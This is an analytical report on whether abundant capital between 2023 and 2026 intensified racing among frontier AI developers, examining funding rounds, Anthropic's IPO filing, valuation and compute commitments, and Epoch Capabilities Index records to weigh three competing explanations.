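# Does Abundant Capital Speed Up the Race Between Frontier AI Developers?

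## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models as capable, or nearly as capable, as any available at the time. They have raised record sums since 2023, and many observers think this money makes them race, releasing models sooner and testing them less because rivals can afford to do the same. Others think companies race because they believe whoever first builds very powerful AI will win everything, and that investors are only funding a race that would happen anyway. A smaller group argues that having plenty of cash lets a company wait.

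If money drives the race, a crash in AI share prices would slow it, but if conviction drives it, the companies would be poorer and still go as fast as their remaining chips allowed.

### Who the developers are and what they buy

Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (September 2025) named five main contenders: Google; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees; xAI, Elon Musk's AI company; and Meta. A year earlier, they wrote, one could have described the contest as Google against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, with Anthropic among the smaller players. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with less money and fewer chips.

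A developer spends most of its money on compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Other costs include staff, sales and fees to business partners.

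A developer can use the same chips to train a new model, run existing models for paying customers, or do safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model of the race in which capacity that serves customers is unavailable for research. Spending on compute therefore does not necessarily advance the frontier, because it may go to serving customers. Spending totals also do not show how much goes to safety. Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in its draft prospectus (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*), though the company claimed elsewhere that 6 per cent of the compute for its AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026.

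### Where the money comes from

A developer that is not on the stock market sells new shares to investors it picks. Analysts call a private sale of $100 million or more a mega-round, and the largest AI rounds run to tens of billions. Some investors take convertible notes instead, which are loans they can later swap for shares. In both cases, the company gives investors mainly ownership in return for their money.

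Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It was the largest debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

A developer that borrows through bonds or loans must repay the money with interest, whether or not its models succeed. Data-centre operators borrow too. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) describes high-yield "junk" debt at two of them, CoreWeave and TeraWulf, and securities backed by the rent that technology companies pay for data centres.

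With project debt, a separate company set up to hold the debt borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the developer, which owes rent but is not the borrower. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, reported several such deals for Anthropic's benefit, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt.

Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are companies that run very large cloud data centres. They can buy chips with profits from their older businesses, and Google uses those profits to train its own frontier models. A developer with such a parent has much less need to persuade outside investors.

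Suppliers also invest in developers. In vendor financing, a supplier invests in or extends credit to a customer who then buys from it. Amazon and Google, for example, own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) traced a wider loop, in which the chipmaker Nvidia was investing in OpenAI while OpenAI took a stake in Nvidia's competitor AMD. A supplier in such a loop may get its money back as orders, so it can have reason to fund a developer whatever it believes about the future of AI.

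Some of this money is speculative capital, which people invest in the hope of future profits rather than on the strength of present earnings. Whether an investment is speculative depends on where the return has to come from, which the legal form of the deal can obscure. A lender whose loan is backed by signed rent is speculating indirectly if the tenant is a developer that pays its rent with investors' money, even if the loan looks safe. Other money does rest on earnings. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, although it still made an operating loss over the half-year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the speculative part in October 2025, when he warned that people would overinvest and lose money.

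### What counts as racing

A developer is racing if it goes faster, or tests less, than it would if its rivals were not moving. Speed alone does not count as racing. A company with no competitors might still train models quickly because customers pay more for better ones.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals, so researchers use different benchmarks instead. Gan compares racing developers with the pace they would keep if one rule bound them all. This is a stricter test than comparing them with a developer that has no rivals, because the common rule accounts for the danger that each company's speed creates for the others, which a lone developer could ignore. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use "race" to mean the fastest speed on a scale that starts at a pause, so a firm can race without hurrying to beat anyone. A claim that developers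 "race" may therefore be true by one benchmark and false by another.

Money could cause faster progress, harder competition or less caution without causing the other two, but people who say that money fuels the race tend to treat all three as one effect.

Faster progress means that better models arrive sooner. A single developer with no rivals could buy it with more chips.

Harder competition means more developers near the frontier, or the same ones fighting harder for customers, staff and chips. It can lower prices while testing stays the same, and some kinds may favour caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market where businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, and so will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety spending. This is little evidence about competition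 between developers, but it is a reason not to equate competition with corner-cutting.

Less caution means, for instance, releasing a model despite known problems or shortening the testing window (the time evaluators have with a near-final model before its release). The usual link to competition, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

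*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, in theory, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. In practice, speed can reduce caution without anyone intending it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers hurry, safety researchers get less time at each level of capability. A company could test each model for the same number of days as before and still understand it less well by the time the next one arrived.

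### Three claims and what each predicts

**(a) Money intensifies racing.** David Hsu of the Wharton School came close to this claim in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, where he said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI". Money could intensify racing by buying chips, by bringing new companies to the frontier, or through debts and contracts. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explained that developers book much of their computing capacity years before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic owes many of those payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt the company. Such a developer needs its next model to sell soon. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needs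 a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, but pressure from rivals would also explain that statement, so it does not favour this claim over the next.

**(b) Winner-take-all beliefs drive racing, and money follows.** A winner-take-all belief is the view that the first developer to reach very powerful AI gains a lasting and decisive lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gets nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone, companies may invest as fast as they can even when they project a loss. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her own policy school, that since a disaster caused by others would reach a firm that stayed out, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

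Some of what developers tell investors hints at the belief. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. But a prospectus is meant to sell shares, and the promise of a huge prize helps sell them, so it is weak evidence of what the founders privately think.

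**(c) Plentiful money relieves pressure and lets developers slow down.** A rich company can survive a quarter of missed sales. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think extra resources may improve safety where there are few competitors, because each firm can then do safety work alongside development. Anthropic, by then very well funded, disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. That is the company's own account, and Mowshowitz interprets the same document to mean that Anthropic will not pace on its own (pacing is deliberately slowing the training or release of stronger models so that safety work can catch up). In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model after poor safety results, the L.A. Times reported, while Altman signalled that the company's stock-market listing would wait because of safety risks. The model and the fundraising were both delayed, apparently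 for the same reason, so this case is weak evidence of how money affects caution.

Each claim needs an observation that could sink it as well as one that would help it.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Money intensifies racing | Some developers get a windfall for reasons unconnected with their models, then cut testing or release sooner, while similar developers without the windfall do not | Funding dries up, and developers go on testing and releasing on the same schedule |
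| (b) Beliefs drive racing, money follows | Developers with little money, whose leaders hold the belief, cut testing as readily as rich ones | Leaders keep professing the belief but lengthen testing once investors turn cautious |
| (c) Money lets developers slow down | Cash-rich developers hold models back for longer than cash-poor rivals with equally capable ones | A developer with years of spending in the bank cuts its testing short because a rival is about to launch |

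The table relies mainly on testing because speed alone does little to distinguish (a) from (b). Chips cost money, so a funding drought would slow training even if developers were still racing and belief supplied all their motive. Shortening a test costs almost nothing, so it is closer to a choice.

The claims can also each be partly true. Belief might supply the motive and money the means, in which case (a) and (b) would each describe part of the process, and the dispute would be over whether motive or money was in short supply. Or (a) might hold for a challenger trying to catch up and (c) for a developer with a comfortable lead. One developer slowing down when rich would therefore not show how money affects the others.

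### Whether money is necessary, and what one more dollar does

One question is whether developers would race at all if capital were scarce. Another is whether one more dollar makes them race harder, given the money they already have. People often answer one and think they have answered the other.

Even if developers need money to race, more money might not speed them up. Once they all have ample cash, chips or electricity may be the limit, and extra money may only bid up the price of those inputs. There are signs of this at Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated its need for compute and ended up "capacity constrained". The article also describes Anthropic competing with OpenAI for scarce processors. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised.

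However, unspent cash still reassures the suppliers and landlords who sign long contracts with the developer. Some of the capacity in those contracts arrives only from 2028, so a dollar raised in 2026 could speed up training two years later. Anyone who looked for faster releases only in the months after a funding round would miss any delayed speedup and might wrongly conclude that the money had no effect.

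Conversely, developers might race even on modest budgets, so that abundant money was not necessary, and still race harder with each additional dollar. The effect of that dollar also depends on who gets it. Google may simply spend a little less of its own profit, while a newcomer may use the money to become another contender at the frontier. Predicting what a market crash would do to the race requires knowing whether abundant money is necessary, but an investor deciding whether to join the next funding round, or a regulator deciding whether to limit it, needs to know the effect of the extra dollar.

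### The order in which to judge the dispute

The first question is whether money was abundant between 2023 and 2026. Funding totals show how much companies raised, but abundance depends on the cost of capital, meaning what a company gives up in ownership or interest for each dollar. The second question is whether development sped up, which can be measured by release dates and training runs. Whether developers cut safety testing short is a separate question with its own evidence. If racing did not increase when money became cheaper, that would count against claim (a) even before considering any theory.

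Formal race models can then show which effects of money are even coherent, and finance research can show which ones turned up in other industries. After that the useful evidence lies in cases where the explanations part ways:

- big funding rounds that did or did not bring a new contender to the frontier
- developers who believed in a decisive prize before money was cheap
- Chinese developers, who have had less of it
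- investors who wanted influence, customers or supply rather than returns
- rich developers that slowed down

Causation comes last because a confounder, something that drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, could produce the whole pattern without one causing the other. For example, a striking new model could draw in investors and alarm rivals in the same week. Throughout, what Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers say about their motives is a claim to check against what they did.

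## How to tell whether money was abundant, 2023–2026

Money was abundant for a developer if it could raise more than it could spend while giving up little ownership and paying little interest. Judging this requires knowing how much the company raised, what the money cost it, and how much cash it had left afterwards. Any of these can mislead on its own. A company may raise a record sum because investors are eager or because its losses force it to. It may also sell shares on excellent terms and still owe its suppliers far more than it has in cash.

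### The amount raised

The table lists the main deals of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now owned by Musk's SpaceX). Valuations for private rounds include the money raised. Terms are those the companies announced or the press reported at the time.

| Date | Company | Deal | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | about $10 billion from Microsoft, as reported | not announced |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | up to $4 billion from Amazon | not announced |
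| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | not announced |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
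| May 2026 | Anthropic | private round (Series H) | $965 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | stock-market listing, about $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion, of $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion, against $1.4 trillion sought |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | stock-market listing, $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion sold privately | about $1.5 trillion |

Funding grew enormously by any count. SV Daily's *Anthropic Valued at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025) described a fairly ordinary venture round, led by the investment firm Lightspeed. Twenty months later, Anthropic raised about thirty times as much from its listing and the accompanying private sale.

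Headline sums overstate the new money, though. About $2 billion of the $81.3 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The private sale to seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, partly fulfilled earlier commitments. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced what it still owed under an earlier agreement, and the chipmaker AMD's purchase also counted towards an earlier commitment. Adding up announcements over several years would therefore count that money twice. SpaceX's listing is also hard to compare because the company builds rockets and satellites, so only part of what it raised can go to xAI's models.

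The amount a company raises also reflects how badly it needs cash. OpenAI's $122 billion in March 2026 was the largest private round in the table, and OpenAI was losing money much faster than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on about $17 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on accounts reported by the writer Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times.

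In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI tried to raise money again, initially asking investors for as much as $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. On 6 November investors wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and people close to the deal expected up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By 12 November the total was $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. That was half of what OpenAI originally wanted, and the valuation was lower than it had sought, though still 47 per cent higher than in March. At the third-quarter rate, $15 billion covers about four months of operating losses.

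Six days later Anthropic priced its listing above the range it had first proposed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 4.4 per cent. The order book probably exaggerates demand, because investors who expect a small allocation ask for more than they want. Some orders also came from index funds, which buy regardless of price. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* cited an estimate that these funds would take about 28 per cent of the shares. Even after large deductions for both effects, Anthropic could have sold far more shares than it did, in the same month that OpenAI fell short. Money was therefore not equally available to all AI developers.

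### The price of the money

The simplest way to price a share sale is by the percentage of the company that investors receive for each $1 billion, which is $1 billion divided by the valuation after the deal. Anthropic gave up about 0.55 per cent of the company for each $1 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and 0.07 per cent by November 2026.

Investors, on the other side of the same deal, ask how much they are paying for a business of a given size. A common measure is the valuation divided by the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two calculations for Anthropic are as follows.

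| Date | Valuation | Share of company per $1 billion raised | Run rate | Valuation per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.55% | over $5 billion | under $37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 0.26% | $14 billion | $27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.10% | $47 billion | $20.50 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.07% | $81 billion | $18.50 |

Between February and May 2026, the share of the company that Anthropic had to sell to raise a billion dollars fell by more than half, because its valuation rose about two and a half times. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled over the same period, so investors in May paid about a quarter less for each dollar of it than investors in February had. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which was based on public documents and written before the prospectus came out, gives the same ratio of valuation to run-rate revenue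 for May, 20.5.

So money became cheaper for Anthropic, but by this measure investors did not become more extravagant. The ownership column is relevant to whether cheap money fuels the race, because it bears on what Anthropic could afford. Signs of a bubble would appear in the last column, which moved in the opposite direction.

Anthropic sold a similar share of itself each time it raised money. The new money came to about 6 per cent of the valuation in March 2025, 7 per cent in September 2025, 8 per cent in February 2026 and 7 per cent in the November listing and private sale together. The founders could therefore raise thirty times as much without having to give up more control. If companies tend to sell a customary share, the amount they raise depends mostly on what investors think they are worth, and a rise in valuations brings them more cash whether or not they have a plan for it.

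The listing cost Anthropic a little more than the ownership figure suggests. Anthropic paid its banks $550 million, under 1 per cent of the sale. It sold the shares at $83 and they closed the first day at $97, so in hindsight it could have raised about $13 billion more for the same shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation also counts shares that employees have yet to receive. Without them, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion, so a billion dollars bought about 0.09 per cent of the company.

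OpenAI's autumn fundraising shows how much the valuation per dollar of run rate depends on the revenue figure the company supplies. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave an annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The original valuation of $1.4 trillion was 20 times the earlier figure, and the reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was 25 times the later one, so the valuation fell in dollars but rose relative to revenue. Neither run rate appears in audited accounts, and the two figures may count revenue shared with partners differently.

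The cost of selling equity also depends on what the company is worth later. Anthropic's $3.5 billion round of March 2025 looked cheap at the time but turned out to be very expensive. The company gave up 1.6 per cent of its ownership for each billion it raised, and at the listing price a stake of that size was worth about $24 billion, before allowing for some dilution from shares issued in between.

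Anthropic's accounts give a rough record of how abundant money was. Some investors held convertible notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record a loss whenever its rising valuation made those notes more valuable. Hindustan Times reported charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic paid none of this in cash. The charges show how much the holders of its early notes gained, and therefore how much Anthropic gave away by raising money before its valuation had risen.

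This complicates the usual link between cheap money and racing. A founder who expects to win nearly everything should see selling 0.07 per cent of the company as expensive, because he thinks that stake will be worth many times more. If he sells it anyway, he must either value speed very highly or be less sure of the prize than he says. An outsider who calls the money cheap assumes that the market's valuation is roughly right or too high.

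### The cash left unspent

Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a US company files before it lists its shares, became public on 26 October 2026 and showed how much money the company had accumulated. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. Outside banking, only Google and the investment group Berkshire Hathaway held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

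Most of Anthropic's cash was new. The company had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?*, so its holdings grew by about $111 billion in six months. Mowshowitz found that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in that time, so investors supplied nearly all of the rest. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on the money, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*.

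Before the filing, outsiders had to guess how much of its funding Anthropic had spent. PitchBook (2026), a company that analyses private investment, wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion and measured its efficiency by dividing the run rate by that sum, which gave 0.37. But Anthropic still held most of the $126.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Subtracting those holdings from everything it had ever raised leaves about $9 billion of investors' money consumed over the company's life, and dividing the run rate by $9 billion gives about 5. PitchBook had confused the amount raised with the amount spent, and anyone who uses funding totals to show how hard a developer is racing can make the same mistake.

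The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. Investors were covering at least half of the compute bill in early 2025, but a year later sales covered all of it and left money for salaries and other costs.

Some of that compute went towards advancing the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and its own use of Claude. The comparable figure for research and internal use a year earlier was $1.20 billion. The split is approximate because Anthropic runs all of this work on the same pool of chips and does not disclose how it divides them.

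Anthropic's $132 billion in June was very large relative to its current spending but modest relative to its planned spending. It would have paid for more than seven years of compute at the pace of the first half of 2026, but Anthropic had signed contracts for far more. Tom's Hardware calculated that its five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Without any revenue from customers, the June cash would cover about fifteen months of those payments, and the $104.8 billion that Anthropic expected from the listing and private sale would cover about another year.

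Nobody outside the company knows the exact total of those contracts, because Anthropic blacked it out in the public filing. The estimates vary with what they count:

- *The New York Times*, where Muppidi and Hirsch published their article, counted contracts worth up to $807 billion.
- Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, using a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

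The larger number includes sums that Anthropic may never pay. According to the filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX's AI business into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. But Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice, Muppidi and Hirsch wrote. Anthropic has a longer commitment to Amazon, for at least $110 billion until 2036.

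A payment that a company must make whether or not it needs the goods works much like a debt. Neither funding tables nor the price investors pay for shares shows these commitments. Anthropic could sell shares on very favourable terms in 2026 partly because it had secured the capacity to keep growing, which it did by promising money it did not yet have. OpenAI is more stretched. By July it had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, Deutscher noted, or about 13 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. The larger estimate of Anthropic's commitments is about 10 times its annualised revenue.

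Muppidi and Hirsch interpreted Anthropic's decision to raise still more money as a sign of how aggressively it was spending. But a company may also raise money it does not yet need because it thinks investors could soon lose interest, and a listing gives employees and early backers a way to sell. A large cash reserve therefore does not show that a company expects to spend it quickly.

### Borrowed money and the large technology companies

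Whatever made money cheap for AI developers was particular to AI and worked mainly through share prices. General credit conditions do not explain it. The US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate near zero until early 2022, but kept it above 5 per cent from mid-2023 until September 2024, while the early rounds in the table took place. Borrowing costs were rising again when Anthropic listed, and fewer companies had gone public since the summer, according to Head Topics.

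Companies that borrowed for AI paid a good deal more. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, raised $20 billion in early November 2026, half from shares and half from debt, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. The debt carries interest of 7 to 8.5 per cent, or $700 million to $850 million a year, based on rates reported in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Anthropic could have raised the same $10 billion that month by selling 0.67 per cent of its shares, with nothing to repay. Oracle had already sold $20 billion of shares before this towards its $40 billion target for the 2027 financial year, so three-quarters of the total came from shares and a quarter from debt.

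Oracle's investors are in effect financing OpenAI. ServerNews put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, which is many times what OpenAI now earns. Oracle says the contract is fully funded, with some of the money coming from Oracle's suppliers. OpenAI's fundraising totals include none of this money, so they would understate its access to chips. Oracle's lenders could lose money if OpenAI cannot pay.

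Anthropic has used arrangements similar to the project debt described earlier. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the filing became public, mentioned a chip lease, reported in the press at about $36 billion, that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, which is the list of what a company owns and owes.

The table of rounds also leaves out Google and Meta, so a measure of abundance based only on private fundraising would miss the developers with the most money. They do not need to sell rounds, and their nearest equivalent to an amount raised is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported capex of about $32 billion in 2023, $52.5 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. Meta's capex rose from about $28 billion to $39 billion to $72 billion over the same years. Not all of this was for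 frontier models, since both companies also run search, advertising and social networks, and Google rents out much of its capacity. Still, their combined annual capex was about $100 billion higher in 2025 than in 2023, while OpenAI's largest round in that period was $40 billion.

In June 2026 even Google, the richest of the contenders, was planning to raise $80 billion of outside money to strengthen its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It already held more cash than Anthropic. If Google does not consider its own profits sufficient, a fall in investors' enthusiasm would affect more than the start-ups.

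### What the disagreement does to the word "speculative"

The measures disagree because different things affect them. The amount a company raises goes up when it needs more money, as with OpenAI, and when investors like it more, as with Anthropic. The ownership price rises with the valuation, but the price per dollar of run rate can fall at the same time if sales grow faster. Cash builds up when money arrives faster than chips and electricity, so part of Anthropic's cash reflects hardware delays as much as investors' willingness to fund it.

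Nearly all of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is speculative, because it rests on profits the company has yet to make. In its best quarter so far, Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion. Four such quarters would make about $4 billion a year, and the valuation is about 375 times that. The company made an operating loss in the next quarter.

But the kind of speculation had changed. In early 2025 investors were paying for compute that customers would not pay for, whereas by 2026 customers were paying for it and investors were betting that Anthropic would grow enough to meet contracts worth several hundred billion dollars. That is still a large bet, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was only about $33 billion. Its $81 billion run rate is much higher because it assumes that the latest sales will last a full year. About a quarter of the nine-month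 revenue came from five customers, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract.

Calling both companies' money "speculative" therefore hides a difference that matters for the race. OpenAI needs investors to keep operating at its present size, since it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. If investors had stopped funding both companies in November 2026, OpenAI would have had to cut back soon after its cash ran out. Anthropic could have kept running and training models at its current scale for years, but would have struggled to meet the contracts it had signed for later.

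Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, the largest and best-documented change in any developer's finances between 2023 and 2026. That makes it the clearest date for testing whether money changes behaviour, although the increase was not strictly a windfall, because Anthropic's sales and models were also improving. If money intensifies racing, Anthropic's release dates and testing should show some sign of it from then on, allowing for the time it takes to turn cash into chips.

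## How to measure racing in release dates and training runs

If money makes developers speed up, they should release better models more often or train them with more computing power. Outsiders can measure both to some extent, although speed alone does not prove that a developer is racing.

### What counts as a release

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Researchers can use these scores to assess whether a release was an advance, which they can't tell from a count of releases.

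Counting release dates is better than counting models, because releasing several models on one day does not mean that a developer is working several times as fast. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 9 July 2026, which should count as one release rather than three.

Version numbers don't show how large an advance is. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, Anthropic gained 5 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 but only 1 point from 4.6 to 4.7. The step from 4.8 to 5, which sounds like the largest, added about 4. A developer can also release more often by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps.

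The length of a lead also depends on which date is used. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. It credits o3's predecessor, o1, with leading the index for 98 days from 17 December 2024, the second-longest lead on record. If o3 was already as capable when OpenAI announced it, o1 led for only three days. Staged access creates the same problem. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before any public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch's table lists an early version of that model without a score.

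Release dates leave out models that a company keeps to itself. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The model that OpenAI withheld in September 2026 is an example. A developer could be working at full speed while its public release count did not rise.

### Counting the dates on which a model set a record

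One way to avoid several of these problems is to count only the dates on which a model beat every earlier model on the ECI, counting each date once. The table does this with Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026. It adds Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out early that month and scored 164 and 166 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The last column totals the main private deals listed earlier but leaves out SpaceX's listing and Anthropic's May 2026 round, so the 2026 figure is too low.

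| Year | Models that set a record | Record dates | Dates with a gain of at least one point | Money raised in the main deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | $14 billion |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1 | 6 | 5 | $12.6 billion |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 7 | 5 | $56.5 billion |
| 2026, to early September | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 5 | over $172 billion |

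The number of record dates rose from six in 2024 to seven in 2025, and 2026 was on course for about nine. The money raised in the first eight months of 2026 was more than thirteen times the 2024 total. The big jump in record dates came between 2023 and 2024, when the sums in the table fell slightly. Allowing a year for the money to take effect makes little difference. Fundraising in 2025 was more than four times the 2024 total, while record dates rose by perhaps a third the following year.

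At least one more record followed in the autumn. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, put the top score at 174 late in 2026 and counted 12 times that the record had passed from one developer to another. The table shows 10 by early September, so the record probably passed between developers twice more, which would bring 2026 to at least eight record dates. This inference compares two versions of the index that may not match exactly.

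The count depends partly on records set by small margins. Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each set a record by less than one point, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Requiring a gain of at least one point removes these four records and leaves five record dates in 2024, five in 2025 and five in 2026 up to early September.

Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, so a record can appear and later disappear. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch's analysis in early July still had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again. The date 9 June 2026 therefore counts as a record in some versions of the data but not in others.

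Money may have had an effect even if the number of record dates rose slowly. Developers scale up training in multiples, so ten times the money might buy one large step forward rather than ten times as many models. The comparison does rule out the idea that releases speed up in proportion to funding.

Anthropic released models with these scores on two dates in the first half of 2025, four in the second half and six in the first half of 2026. Its cash and short-term investments rose more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, but its releases had already become more frequent. It must also have been training the models it released in February 2026 before that month's $30 billion round closed. Anthropic had also raised $13 billion in September 2025, so the count cannot separate the effect of money from the effects of growing sales or better methods.

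### How long a leader stays in front

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days. In its July 2026 analysis, Epoch found that none of the later leaders had lasted 100 days and that their median lead was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads include o1's 98 days, o1-mini's 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84.

These short leads suggest intense competition, though some of them ended when a company replaced its own model. Seventeen different models had led since GPT-4 lost the top spot, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* incorrectly reported as the lead changing hands 17 times. In Epoch's September scores, eight of the 17 replaced a model from the same developer, which was OpenAI each time. OpenAI held the top score from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and from December 2025 to June 2026 with another four.

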